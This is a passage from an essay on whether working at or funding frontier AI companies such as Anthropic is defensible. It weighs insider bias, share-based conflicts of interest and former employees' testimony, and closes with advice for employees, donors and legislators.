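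Buterin could answer that people apply rules with mistaken ideas about themselves. He asks what follows if both sides in most conflicts have a good cause, in which case a group that shows no mercy because it knows it is right may lead the world to ruin. A careless company that believes it is careful would keep racing under Alexander's rule but would have to stop under the stricter one. Among the arguments for Anthropic's strategy, CA23 lists that modern people "are not that moral", which might justify the company gaining power, but Anthropic's rivals could say the same about its staff.

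One way around this problem would be to let outsiders decide which companies are careful. If a company could continue only while independent evaluators judged its safeguards adequate, being careful would help it more than believing it was careful. Such a test would be closer to one of Alexander's asymmetric weapons than a race for chips and engineers, which are as useful to careless companies as to careful ones.

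### Do insiders lose their judgement?

When Buterin blames small-coalition thinking, he also makes a testable claim about psychology. If people at a careful company gradually come to see its interests as humanity's, the company may stop being careful without anyone deciding that it should.

The most detailed testimony that an altruistic argument can weaken a company's principles comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that if Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, its staff have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that do so. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make a decision that risked putting it behind.

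Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also says that Anthropic recently reversed a safety policy decision to drop zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store a business customer's data. He attributes the reversal to competitive pressure.

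He also thinks Anthropic's staff have a motive to distrust other companies, especially OpenAI, because the better they think of their rivals, the harder it is to justify their own racing. He did not see the full extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he had left and talked to hundreds of people outside. He still gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices, which include moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

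Outsiders can check one prediction in Zarkesh's letter. He called OpenAI's publication of its loss figures an olive branch, and feared that Anthropic would find it hard to trust a competitor or support a rule that hurt its own position, since there are reasonable arguments against almost any way of slowing down. About a week later, Anthropic published its own figures but objected to OpenAI's measure. Publishing the figures counts somewhat against Zarkesh's fear. The objections fit it, but a neutral expert could reasonably have raised them too. A clearer test will come if the companies agree on a measure and Anthropic has to decide whether to follow it when it is falling behind its competitors.

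Money is a more familiar reason to expect bias, and Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made it much stronger. If an employee owns $9 million of shares and a long pause would cut their price by a third, the pause would cost her $3 million. Some employees have promised much of their wealth to charity. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his shares and telling him that all the co-founders had done so. If the employee had made that pledge, she would lose only $1 million, but her charities would lose $2 million. A pledge therefore weakens her selfish reason to keep the price high but adds an altruistic one, which she may find harder to recognise as a conflict of interest.

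Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role for some months in 2022 and 2023. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him there and has since spread across the Bay Area. If he is right, the problem began long before the stock offering. He warns that he is writing from memory and favours emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them does not break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

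Joe Carlsmith discussed the conflict openly when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He accepted shares and said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all. The commenter thought people who help shape a model's character should not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude it is unsafe. That seems right, and the share offering should make the problem easier to fix, because employees of a private company often have trouble selling their shares, while owners of public shares can sell them once any restrictions end.

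Some evidence also counts against the prediction, at least in its simple form. Moskovitz's stake is worth billions, yet he has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic and AI in general are moving too fast for society to control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger backed Jacob Coxon after Coxon resigned, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. Carlsmith published his essay in favour of restraining AI about four months after he joined Anthropic. These people still seem able to speak out, although Hubinger and Carlsmith stayed at the company, and frank employees may not change what a company does.

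Contracts can also limit what people say. In a statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a LessWrong discussion thread, Anthropic acknowledged that it used to put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and some foreign employment contracts. It said it was removing them, it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and critics had never risked losing shares they had already earned.

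When Alexander defended the companies against the charge that their warnings are a sales trick, he also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, so we don't need a financial motive to explain why company leaders give such warnings. But shareholders have a financial motive to underestimate the danger from their own company, so someone who sincerely warns that AI may kill everyone can still be too quick to believe that Anthropic is the one that should build it.

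Individual stories cannot show how common this is, partly because people who leave a company usually think worse of it than people who stay. Surveying the same people over time would give better evidence. Researchers could ask new employees, before they start work and every year afterward, how dangerous they think their employer is, how far they trust its rivals and what would make them resign. If employees came to see their employer more favorably, while people who had turned down similar jobs did not change their minds, that would support the prediction. Surveying employees before and after they sold their shares would also help. Comparing large shareholders with small ones would be less useful, because early employees probably own more shares and may have had different beliefs from the start.

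### Advice for an employee, a donor and a legislator

For an employee, the constraint is a reason to leave capabilities work unless she has an exceptional justification for staying. If the prediction about insiders is true, she should not trust herself or her managers to judge whether she has one. She could ask informed people with no stake in the company and write down in advance what would make her leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it, so some of the outsiders most useful to her may now be harder to reach.

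Buterin's rule is less demanding for her if she thinks other companies might reciprocate. She could stay and press for a pause that ends if nobody joins it, as Irving recommends, while encouraging people at rival companies to do the same. But someone who accepts an absolute constraint cannot stay in capabilities work on these grounds, even if resigning makes everyone slightly less safe.

Donors are further from the work, but those who accept the constraint should still avoid investing in a developer, because the money also pays for building AI. Buterin's rule favours projects that are useful no matter who is ahead, such as ways to verify a pause. The prediction matters to donors because they often rely on experts who have worked at AI companies or own shares in them. As Anthropic's employees give away their new wealth, more charities will also depend on its share price. A donor could ask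 grant applicants to disclose such ties and deliberately fund critics who have none.

Legislators are in a different position because they decide what to forbid others to do. A pacifist can refuse to work in an arms factory without believing that the state should close it. Similarly, someone may think it wrong to work at Anthropic and still oppose a ban, perhaps because she expects the ban to fail or to help a worse developer abroad. To justify a ban, a legislator needs evidence about the size of the danger and what other countries would do.

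The moral arguments do support some laws. If the work is wrong because companies endanger people who never agreed to it, the state has a reason to step in, as it does with dangerous driving. Buterin's rule gives legislators a reason to bind all companies equally, including the ones they admire. Likewise, the government in Pace's Mexican example can arrest both militias without first deciding which has the better people. If the prediction about insiders is true, legislators should also protect whistleblowers, give safety decisions to people who own no AI shares, and own none themselves.
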